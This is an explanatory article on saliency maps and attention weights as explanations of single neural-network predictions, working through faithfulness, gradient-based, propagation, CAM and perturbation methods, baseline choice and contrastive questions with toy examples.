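# Saliency maps and attention weights as explanations of individual predictions, and how far they can be trusted

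## What are these explanations, and what would make one faithful?

People read saliency maps and attention weights as explanations of a single output of a neural network. A saliency map scores each part of one input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a sentence, for its supposed importance to the output. Software usually displays these scores as a heatmap over the input. Attention weights are numbers that some networks compute while producing their output, and they can also be displayed as a heatmap. Researchers disagree about how much either shows about what a network used to produce its output.

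Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one as evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The two look essentially alike, so the husky heatmap cannot explain why the label is "husky" rather than "flute". It also doesn't show what the network did with the region it marks. Rudin adds that papers tend to print only the map for the correct label, which hides such similarities.

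For text, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) colours the words of a film review by their attention weights. The network scores the review at 0.01, close to certainly negative, and the word "waste", in "what a waste of time", stands out. A reader might take this to mean that "waste" was largely responsible for the score. Jain and Wallace found a quite different set of weights that gives the same 0.01, and researchers have disputed the implications ever since.

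### Logits, gradients and attention

A classifier takes an input and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. The raw score of a class is its logit. The softmax then turns the logits S into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total: P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(S_k). The difference matters because the probability of a class can rise while its logit stays the same. If two classes have logits 2 and 1, the first has probability 0.73. Lowering the second logit to 0 raises the first class's probability to 0.88. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits for this reason when they generated images typical of a class.

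The gradient of a logit with respect to the input gives, for each input value, the rate at which the logit changes when that value rises slightly and the others stay fixed. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so its gradient has as many entries, and one backward pass through the network computes them all. In a convolutional image network, small filters slide over the picture. Each filter's responses form a feature map, a grid that follows the layout of the picture. In deep layers the grid is coarse, and each cell covers a large patch of the picture.

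Text enters a network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network replaces each token with a vector, and an encoder then mixes information between positions, which leaves one vector hᵢ for position i. An attention layer compares each hᵢ with another vector q, the query (in question answering, an encoding of the question), and averages the hᵢ accordingly:

eᵢ = φ(hᵢ, q)

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

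c = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

The αᵢ are the attention weights. The softmax makes them positive and makes them sum to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Jain and Wallace use two common choices for φ. One is additive, vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q), where v, W₁ and W₂ are learned in training. The other is the scaled dot product, hᵢ·q / √m, where m is the length of the vectors. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general form, in which the layer scores one set of vectors, the keys, and averages another set, the values.

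If the last layer multiplies c by a weight vector θ to get the logit, the logit equals Σᵢ αᵢ (θ·hᵢ), so each position contributes its attention weight times θ·hᵢ. A position with weight 0.67 adds nothing if θ·hᵢ is zero, while a position with weight 0.09 takes 1.8 off the logit if θ·hᵢ is −20. The vector hᵢ can also represent more than the word at position i. In the encoder described in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), each vector carries information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around position i. A large weight at "waste" may therefore be a weight on "what a waste of time".

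Saliency maps and attention weights have separate origins. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the gradient of the class probability as an explanation for any classifier. Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks, scoring each pixel by the size of the logit's gradient, and expected the high scores to fall on the object. In the same year, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image and observed how the output changed. Attention was introduced to improve machine translation. Earlier networks encoded the whole source sentence in one fixed-length vector, and their translations got much worse as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau and colleagues computed a new weighted average for each word of the translation and trained the weights together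 with the rest of the network. They used the weights as explanations from the start, plotting them as a grid of English against French words and taking the strong cells to show which source positions were more important. For "European Economic Area", the strong cells ran in reverse order, as French word order requires.

### One prediction, or the model as a whole

Both kinds of heatmap are instance-level explanations, meaning they concern one prediction on one input. Baehrens and colleagues contrasted this with feature selection, which ranks the features once for a whole dataset. They trained a classifier to separate the iris species *versicolor* from *setosa* and *virginica*. Petal size mattered most throughout, but the individual explanations pointed in opposite directions, which a single ranking would not show. *Setosa* petals are smaller than those of *versicolor*, and *virginica* petals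 are larger. Conversely, a heatmap for one photograph is no evidence of how the network treats the next.

Saliency maps and attention weights also differ in their relation to the prediction. Software computes a saliency map after the fact, and the network would return the same prediction without it, whereas attention weights are used to compute the prediction. Rudin objects to after-the-fact explanations in general because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She recommends models that people can read directly. Attention may not meet this standard, even though its weights are part of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use attention as their example when they warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. The formula above supports their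 warning, because the weight αᵢ shows exactly how the layer mixed its vectors but not which words influenced the output.

### Faithful, plausible, well placed

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that authors often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. There is no agreed way to compare reasoning processes, so most tests of faithfulness check only whether the explanation matches what the model's output depends on. For images, researchers also measure a third property, localisation, which is the overlap between the map and a region that people have marked. One measure is whether the brightest pixel lies inside the marked region, and another is the fraction of the map's total score that falls there.

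In an invented example, a hospital scans patients with suspected brain tumours on one machine, which prints a small mark in the corner of every image, and scans everybody else on another. A classifier trained on these images can score well by detecting the mark. The mark is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the data but isn't what people meant the model to learn. Suppose the classifier's output depends only on the mark, and it is given a scan that does contain a tumour.

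- A heatmap that sits on the tumour is plausible and well localised, and it is unfaithful.
- A heatmap on the corner mark is faithful, though a radiologist would dismiss it and it misses the tumour entirely.
- A heatmap on the swollen tissue beside the tumour may convince the radiologist while it falls outside the marked outline and has nothing to do with the output.
- A thin speckle scattered inside the outline counts as localisation and persuades nobody.

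The first heatmap could have looked exactly the same if the classifier had used the tumour, so one cannot tell from the heatmap alone whether it did.

Models do learn shortcuts of this sort. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes models for detecting covid-19 from chest X-rays that used the label of the portable X-ray machine, which is generally associated with sicker patients. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples and pen annotations among the cues that correlate with a diagnosis but have no bearing on the disease.

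Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured localisation and faithfulness separately on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. They added a term to the training objective that rewards heatmaps for following the image when it is cropped or flipped. The share of scans whose brightest heatmap pixel fell on the tumour rose from 27% to 36%, and the fraction of the total heatmap score inside the tumour outline rose from 11% to 18%. They measured faithfulness with three tests that remove or restore highlighted parts of the image and record the effect on the output. One score improved (0.73 to 0.78), another got worse (0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and the third stayed at 0.57. The study used one dataset, one network design and one random seed, and the changes in the first two faithfulness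 scores are no bigger than the spread between subsets of patients. It seems fair to conclude only that the maps moved towards the tumour without a detectable gain in faithfulness.

A heatmap that highlights a possible shortcut also doesn't show that the network learned to use it as a clue to the class. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using images where a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. The networks learned the shortcut. The chance that they ranked a random dog above a random cat was 0.92 on images marked in the same proportions, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Heatmaps from five methods highlighted the watermark, but they also highlighted it in networks trained with the watermark equally common in both classes and in networks trained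 without it. Whether the watermark was a clue to the class during training made only a marginal difference to the heatmaps. The networks trained without it did slightly worse when it appeared (0.87 against 0.90), so their output depended on it a little and the highlight was not simply false.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Comparing explanations with human-marked answers also fails, because wrong predictions need faithful explanations as much as right ones do. Better user performance does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though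 none of the highlights would be faithful.

That leaves testing explanations against the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the existing tests, without endorsing any of them. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. Rudin gives a counterexample in which one model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. A second model may reproduce those predictions fairly accurately through a different computation that uses race, because race correlates with those features in the data. The second assumption is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when its outputs are similar, so the explanations should be similar too. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently.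 A heatmap can be faithful only if this third assumption holds, and the assumption suggests testing a heatmap by deleting the parts it marks as important.

All three are better at refuting a method than at confirming one. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic who tries hard enough will always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and judging whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or region of inputs.

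### What does a linear model use?

Even the phrase "what the output depends on" has more than one meaning. Take a model with no hidden layers, in which the parts contribute independently by construction:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·x₁ + 0.1·x₂, at the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 50.

The output is 8. One way to rank the inputs is by sensitivity, the change in output per unit change in the input. This is 3 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first. Another way is by contribution, the part of the output that is due to an input having its present value instead of a reference value, or baseline. With a baseline of zero, x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes 5, so x₂ ranks first. Both rankings are correct, and they differ even though the model is fully known.

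As *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out, sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. If x₂ is a length in centimetres and someone rewrites the model in metres, its coefficient becomes 10 and its value 0.5. The contribution of x₂ is still 5, but its sensitivity is now also higher than that of x₁, although the model makes the same predictions. Contribution depends on the choice of baseline. Measured from x₂ = 40 instead of zero, x₂ contributes only 1, which is less than x₁ contributes.

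Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example to show when each ranking is useful. An investor puts x₁ = $100,000 into one investment and x₂ = $1,000 into another, and ends up with 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂ = $115,000. An extra dollar should go into the second investment, which returns about ten times as much per dollar, but the first produced $105,000 of the final total. Ancona and colleagues think that an explanation should usually show how much each input contributed to the total. Simonyan and colleagues had started from the effect of changing an input, since for a linear model they took the size of a pixel's coefficient as its importance.

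Papers use "local" and "global" in opposite ways. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global", whereas *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the coefficients of a linear model "global" and the coefficients times the inputs "local". The choice between sensitivity and contribution also affects testing. In the first example, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5. A test that deletes features and records the drop would therefore mark the sensitivity ranking as wrong, even though both coefficients are correct.

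## How is a saliency map computed, and what question does each method answer?

In the linear model above, each coefficient holds for every input. A neural network has no fixed coefficients. Its output may depend on a feature in one photograph and not in the next, or depend on it only while some other feature is missing. A small function is enough to show what this does to saliency maps:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂), at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline.

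*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a tiny network with two inputs and one hidden unit, h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). The function max(0, z) is the ReLU, a standard building block of image networks. The network's output is 1 − h, which is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). Either input alone would also bring the output to 1, like a detector that responds when at least one of two cues is present. The output stops rising once the inputs sum to 1, so at (1, 1), where they sum to 2, it is saturated.

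Large networks saturate too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes a test in which Inception, an image classifier, scored photographs as they were brightened in steps from black to their normal intensity. For most photographs, the class score flattened by about a fifth of normal brightness. The logits flattened as well, so the softmax alone does not explain the saturation.

### Gradients at the input

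Simonyan and colleagues justified the plain gradient map by approximating the network near one image I₀ with a linear function:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

The map shows the absolute value of each entry of w, so it doesn't show whether increasing an input would raise or lower the output. A colour pixel has three entries, and the map uses the largest absolute value. The method needs no baseline. In the example, the gradient is (0, 0) because a slight change to either input leaves the output at 1.

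Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. For a linear model, this is exactly the feature's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. For other models, it treats the slope at the input as constant all the way from zero. Shrikumar and colleagues show how large the resulting error can be, using a single unit, max(0, x − 10). At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01, yet gradient times input assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the constant. Just below x = 10, it assigns zero to x. In the running example the slopes are zero, so the products are too.

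In deep networks the gradient can also vary almost like noise between neighbouring inputs, which produces speckled maps. SmoothGrad averages it over N copies of the input with random noise added:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/N) Σₙ ∂f(x + εₙ)/∂xᵢ, where εₙ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that with many samples this average equals the gradient of a blurred version of f. If the software averages the sizes of the gradients instead, as it often does, the result is not the gradient of any blurred function. The scores depend heavily on σ, which the user picks. At (1, 1) with σ = 0.2, almost every noisy copy stays on the flat part of the function and both scores are close to zero. With σ = 0.5 they are 0.08 each, and with σ = 1 they are 0.24, because more copies land where the function still slopes.

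### Integrated Gradients and completeness

If the slope at the input is uninformative, one can collect slopes on the way there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and average the gradient along it:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the line runs through the points (α, α). The slope in each direction is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Each input moves by 1, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

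The scores add up to 1, the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. This equality is called completeness, and it holds for any network whose gradient exists almost everywhere along the line. To see why, let g(α) be the output at a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over the features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that g(1) − g(0) equals the sum of the scores.

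Completeness gives the scores a unit and, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), gives meaning to their magnitude and sign, so one can add them up over groups of features. For a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of one prediction and all other pairs for −3%. Summing the entries of a plain gradient map gives no comparable figure.

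In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. With five evenly spaced points in the example, two fall on the slope and three on the flat part. Each score is then 0.4, and their total of 0.8 is a fifth below the true difference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this gap and adding points until it is small. They usually needed between 20 and 300 gradient computations to get within 5%, and between 100 and 1,000 for a translation network.

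Completeness does not determine how to divide the total among the features. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as having one unknown for each feature and a single prediction to fix them all. In the example, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both add up to 1, and raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives (1, 0). Any path from baseline to input produces a complete set of scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. That is a reasonable convention, but it does not follow from anything in the network.

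### Changing the backward pass

To compute a gradient, software passes a signal backwards from the output through each layer. Several methods change this procedure only at ReLUs. Let z be a ReLU's input in the forward pass and R the signal that reaches it in the backward pass.

- The ordinary gradient passes R on if z is positive, and otherwise passes on zero.
- The deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus passes R on if R is positive, whatever z was.
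- Guided backpropagation passes R on only if both are positive.

Wang and colleagues note that the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation cannot identify features that count against a class, because they discard negative signals. They can also discard evidence in favour of it. In Shrikumar and colleagues' network, raising h lowers the output, so the signal that reaches h is −1 and guided backpropagation drops it. The scores are therefore (0, 0) at both (1, 1) and (0.2, 0.2), although the true gradient at (0.2, 0.2) is (1, 1). A network that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) has the same output for non-negative inputs, but guided backpropagation gives it scores of (1, 1) at both points. The scores evidently describe something other than the function, which fits the later finding that guided backpropagation maps barely change when random numbers replace the network's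 weights.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back shares of the output instead of slopes. It starts with the output score as the "relevance" of the output unit and splits it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each fed in:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times its weight into unit j.

The rule is unstable when the denominator is close to zero, so a common variant adds a small constant to it. Other variants give more weight to positive contributions, and users often apply different rules at different depths. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) argues that LRP reduces to gradient times input when a network's units are piecewise linear, as ReLUs are. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for ReLU networks without constant terms. In the example, h is 0 and contributes nothing to the output, so h, x₁ and x₂ receive no relevance,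 and LRP attributes the whole output to the constant 1. Researchers have since extended LRP to transformers.

DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, also runs the network on a reference input and uses the differences between the two runs. When the input changes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the number entering the ReLU falls by 2, from 1 to −1, and h falls by 1. DeepLIFT therefore uses a slope of 0.5 at this unit, where the gradient is 0, and the scores are (0.5, 0.5). Like Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT satisfies completeness, and it needs only one backward pass.

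This saving has a price. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that return the same output for every input:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

At (3, 1), with (0, 0) as reference, both networks return 1. DeepLIFT with its standard "Rescale" rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. LRP scores also differ between the two networks. Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule and LRP's standard rules in one table as independent of how a network is wired, but another of their tables calls this independence conditional. The counterexample uses only ReLUs and sums, so the unconditional entry looks like a mistake. It is less clear whether the dependence is a defect. It should bother someone who only wants to know how outputs depend on inputs, but someone who wants an account of a particular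 network's internal computation might expect different computations to get different scores.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

Feature-map methods stop the backward pass partway. Class activation mapping (CAM) requires a network that averages each of its final feature maps over the whole grid and then takes a weighted sum of the averages. If Aᵏ is feature map k, Z the number of grid cells and w the weights for class c, then

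S_c = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ + constant.

Changing the order of the sums gives each cell (i, j) its own value, Σₖ wₖ · Aᵏᵢⱼ, and these values make up the CAM heatmap. Their average is the logit without its constant, so for this type of network CAM divides that amount exactly among the cells. It doesn't divide a cell's value among the many pixels the cell covers, so a bright cell is only indirect evidence about any one pixel.

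Grad-CAM removes the restriction on the network's design by replacing the learned weights with averaged gradients:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏᵢⱼ).

On a network where CAM works, the gradient is wₖ/Z in every cell, and Grad-CAM returns the CAM heatmap up to scale, with the negative cells set to zero. On other networks, averaging the gradients can make the heatmap misleading. Suppose a single feature map has two cells, both with activation 1, and the logit is twice the first cell minus the second. The gradients are 2 and −1, their average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM colours both cells equally, even though the second lowers the logit. The variant HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives 2 and −1 here.

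Saturation after the chosen layer affects Grad-CAM just as it affects a plain gradient. If x₁ and x₂ in the running example are two cells of one feature map, both gradients are zero and the Grad-CAM heatmap is blank.

The method needs only one backward pass, and the user chooses the layer. Most people choose the last convolutional layer because, according to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), they expect it to offer the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail. The resulting map is coarse. If that layer has a 7 by 7 grid, the software stretches 49 numbers over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so each number covers a square 32 pixels wide. This enlargement partly produces the smooth blobs that make these maps look tidy and that researchers also use to draw boxes around objects. Score-CAM doesn't use gradients. It turns each feature map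 into a mask, applies the mask to the picture and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight, which requires one forward pass per feature map.

### Hiding parts of the input

Perturbation methods need only the ability to run the model. The simplest is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus used on photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. One slides a patch across the image and records the drop in the score at each position:

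occlusion(patch) = f(x) − f(x with the patch replaced).

Occlusion directly measures the effect of removing part of the input, provided that the replacement counts as removal. The user chooses the patch size, the step between positions and what to put in the patch's place. Moving a 16-pixel patch 8 pixels at a time over a 224 by 224 image takes 729 runs of the network. In the example, setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero leaves the other in place, so the output stays at 1 and the drop is 0. A patch that covers both inputs would produce a drop of 1, so patch size can determine whether a feature that appears twice in an image shows up on the map.

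RISE (randomised input sampling for explanation) hides many random parts at once. A mask z has a 1 for each visible feature and a 0 for each hidden one, and p is the chance that a feature is visible:

RISEᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ f(x masked by zₙ) · zₙᵢ / p.

With enough masks, this converges to the average output while feature i is visible. In the example, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is visible, so the scores are (1, 1). RISE subtracts nothing from this average, so even irrelevant features get high scores. With p = 1/2, a third input with no effect on f would score 0.75. A RISE map is informative only about which features score higher than others.

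LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also runs the model on masked inputs. It then fits a simple model, typically linear with few non-zero coefficients, to predict the output from the mask. The coefficients are the scores. Masked inputs that resemble the original get more weight in the fit. The example has four masked versions, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four have equal weight, the fitted coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5. If each hidden feature multiplies a version's weight by 0.1, both coefficients fall to 0.09, since the fit now mostly concerns inputs with little or nothing hidden. The user chooses the weighting, which pixels or words to hide together, what to replace them with and how many samples to draw.

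Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. One adds the features one at a time to the baseline, in every possible order, and gives each feature its average effect at the moment it arrives:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where d is the number of features, S runs over the sets that don't include i, and v(S) is the output with only the features in S present. If x₁ arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ arrives first, the roles are reversed. The averages are (0.5, 0.5). Shapley values also satisfy completeness, and for a given v they are the only scores that do so while treating interchangeable features alike, giving zero to features that never change v, and adding up correctly when two models are added.

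An exact calculation requires v for all 2^d sets, which is over a million for 20 features. SHAP is a family of methods that approximate Shapley values. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, is a LIME regression with weights chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if every mask is included.

SHAP users also have to decide what v(S) means. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, both features average zero in the data, and x₂ is always a copy of x₁. One option is to replace missing features with values drawn from the data, regardless of the features that remain. For the input (1, 1), this gives attributions of (1, 0). Another is to replace them with values that fit the remaining features. Since x₁ can be inferred from x₂, this gives (0.5, 0.5), so half the credit goes to a feature that has no effect on the model's output. Sarpong and Commey report that specialists disagree about which option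 to use. The first requires running the model on impossible inputs, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. If the aim is only to find out what the model's output depends on, crediting x₂ seems the worse problem.

### One function, several right answers

| Method | Scores at (1, 1) | Cost of one map | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | 1 backward pass | signed scores or sizes |
| Gradient × input | (0, 0) | 1 backward pass | what a value of zero stands for |
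| SmoothGrad | (0.08, 0.08) if σ = 0.5 | 1 backward pass per noisy copy | σ, number of copies |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | usually 20 to 300 backward passes | baseline, number of steps |
| Guided backpropagation | (0, 0) or (1, 1), depending on wiring | 1 backward pass | none beyond the score to explain |
| LRP | (0, 0) | 1 backward pass | rule for each layer |
| DeepLIFT | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 backward pass | reference, rule |
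| Grad-CAM | (0, 0) | 1 backward pass | layer |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | 1 forward pass per position | patch size, step, replacement |
| RISE | (1, 1) | 1 forward pass per mask | masks, replacement |
| LIME | (0.5, 0.5), or less with local weighting | 1 forward pass per sample | grouping, weighting, replacement |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | 2^d forward passes, fewer with sampling | meaning of "absent" |

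All of these numbers are correct. The gradient measures the effect of nudging each input, and occlusion measures the effect of deleting it; here, neither change affects the output. The output does rise by 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and half each is the natural way to share that rise because the two inputs play identical roles. Errors arise when someone reads one quantity as another. It would be wrong to conclude from the gradient's (0, 0) that the function ignores both inputs, because deleting both brings the output to zero. It would also be wrong to take 0.5 to mean that deleting x₁ would halve the output.

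Much of the disagreement between methods comes from how far from the input they evaluate the model. SmoothGrad's scores approach 0.5 as the noise grows, and LIME's approach zero as its weighting becomes more local. Methods that evaluate the model equally far from the input can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values on min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so Integrated Gradients attributes the full output of 1 to it, giving (1, 0). Raising either input alone leaves the output at 0, so the Shapley values split the credit equally, giving (0.5, 0.5). They were promoting Integrated Gradients, but concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

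Such differences are common outside toy functions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that disagreement between methods is informative about the model only if the methods use the same baseline, path and way of removing features. A heatmap is therefore hard to interpret if these choices are not stated.

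### The baseline

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula for Integrated Gradients is zero wherever the input equals the baseline. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero, however much the prediction depends on it. For example, suppose a network that detects black feathers has a logit of 2 − 2x, where x is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If that pixel is black, it scores 0 with a black baseline, 1 with a mid-grey one and 2 with a white one. But a white baseline gives every white pixel a score of zero. Covering a black region with a black patch also gives a score of zero, because the picture doesn't change.

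In the running example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) changes the scores from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.17, 0.33). The scores now add up to 0.5 instead of 1, because the output at the new baseline is already 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are (0, 0), because x₁ = 1 already brings the output to its final value. Sarpong and Commey report that on real data, switching from a zero baseline to the average input can reverse the sign of most scores.

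Sundararajan and colleagues suggest two requirements for the baseline. The model's score for it should be near zero, so that the values in the map add up to roughly the prediction itself, and it should contain no signal of its own. The second requirement rules out an image of something else that has been altered imperceptibly to score zero, because features of that image would appear in the map. A black image meets both requirements for object recognition. Random noise also contains no objects, but they find that black may give cleaner maps. For text, they replace each word's vector with zeros. No word has this vector, but they justify using it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

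Shrikumar and colleagues leave more of the choice of baseline to the user, who should ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits on a black background, they use black. For DNA, they use the typical frequencies of the four letters, or they shuffle the sequence several times and average the scores over the shuffled versions. For photographs, users can also average the scores over many baselines, using other images from the dataset. This reduces the blind spot for black pixels but multiplies the computation needed.

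Gradient times input also has a baseline, but it is always zero, so nobody has to choose it. Which image zero represents depends on how the software prepares its images. Many networks, including that of Simonyan and colleagues, take images with the average colour subtracted, so zero represents a greyish image rather than a black one. Two programs that both report gradient times input may therefore be using different baseline images.

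Another problem with the straight line from a black baseline is that most of the points on it are dimmed photographs, unlike the images used in training. If the score flattens by a fifth of normal brightness, as it usually does in Inception, most of what Integrated Gradients adds up comes from the darkest fifth of the path. The pixel scores still sum to the right total, but they largely reflect how the network responds to nearly black images.

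### Why this class, or why this class and not that one?

All of these methods explain a number that the user chooses, usually the logit of the predicted class. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that explaining this logit often doesn't tell people what they want to know. They classify questions by frame of reference and level of detail. The frame of reference is pointwise in "why husky?" and contrastive in "why husky and not shih-tzu?" The level of detail can be a single class, such as husky, or a group of classes, such as dogs.

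To move between these questions, they keep the method and change the score it explains. With f_A for the score of class A, and G and H for groups of classes:

- "Why a sports car?" uses f_A.
- "Why a sports car and not a convertible?" uses f_A − f_B.
- "Why a car?" uses the sum of the scores of all classes in G.
- "Why a sports car and not another car?" uses f_A minus the sum over the other classes in G.
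- "Why a car and not a truck?" uses the sum over G minus the sum over H.

The features a map highlights can depend on whether it explains one class or the choice between two. Suppose a dog-shaped outline adds 5 to the logits of both husky and shih-tzu, while blue eyes add 1 to husky and subtract 1 from shih-tzu. A map for "why husky?" gives the outline 5 and the eyes 1. A map for "why husky and not shih-tzu?" scores the difference between the logits, so the outline gets 0 and the eyes get 2. Someone who used the first map to answer the second question would wrongly conclude that the outline mattered most.

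For Grad-CAM, Elisha and colleagues take the gradient of f_A − f_B, computed from logits, and leave out the final step that sets negative values to zero, so negative regions mark evidence for class B. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and this version of Grad-CAM are all linear in the score, so the contrastive map is the map for A minus the map for B. In Rudin's husky and flute example, subtracting the two maps would remove whatever they share and leave what favours "husky". The subtraction has to use the maps' raw values, because if the software has stretched each map to fill the same colour range, two maps can look alike even when one has much larger values.

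The formula for "why a sports car and not another car?" subtracts the sum of the other car classes' scores from the sports car's score, so evidence shared by all cars can appear to count against a sports car. The car group in one of Elisha and colleagues' examples has ten classes. If the scores are logits, a wheel that adds 5 to all ten would get 5 − 45 = −40. Dividing the sum by nine, the number of other classes, would let the shared evidence cancel, as it does between two classes.

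Even the choice between logit and probability shifts the question. The gradient of the logarithm of a class's probability is

∇ log P(c) = ∇S_c − Σₖ P(k) · ∇S_k.

The second term is the average gradient over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A map for a probability therefore contrasts the class with other classes, mainly the most probable ones, while a map for a logit makes no such comparison.

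Elisha and colleagues also tested ten combinations of method and network type on three image datasets by blacking out the highlighted pixels and recording how the relevant probabilities changed. Scores were higher for questions about groups than for questions about single classes, and they infer that group questions are easier to answer faithfully. That inference is shaky because each type of question has its own formula, so the scores may not be on the same scale. Comparisons within one type of question are safer. On the convolutional networks, Integrated Gradients came last for all four types of question, which they attribute to its diffuse maps. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which three of the four researchers had helped develop, scored best throughout.

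## Does the map change when the trained weights are replaced by random ones?

A network's weights hold what it learned in training, so a map that depends on that learning should change when random numbers replace the weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and some popular methods did badly on them.

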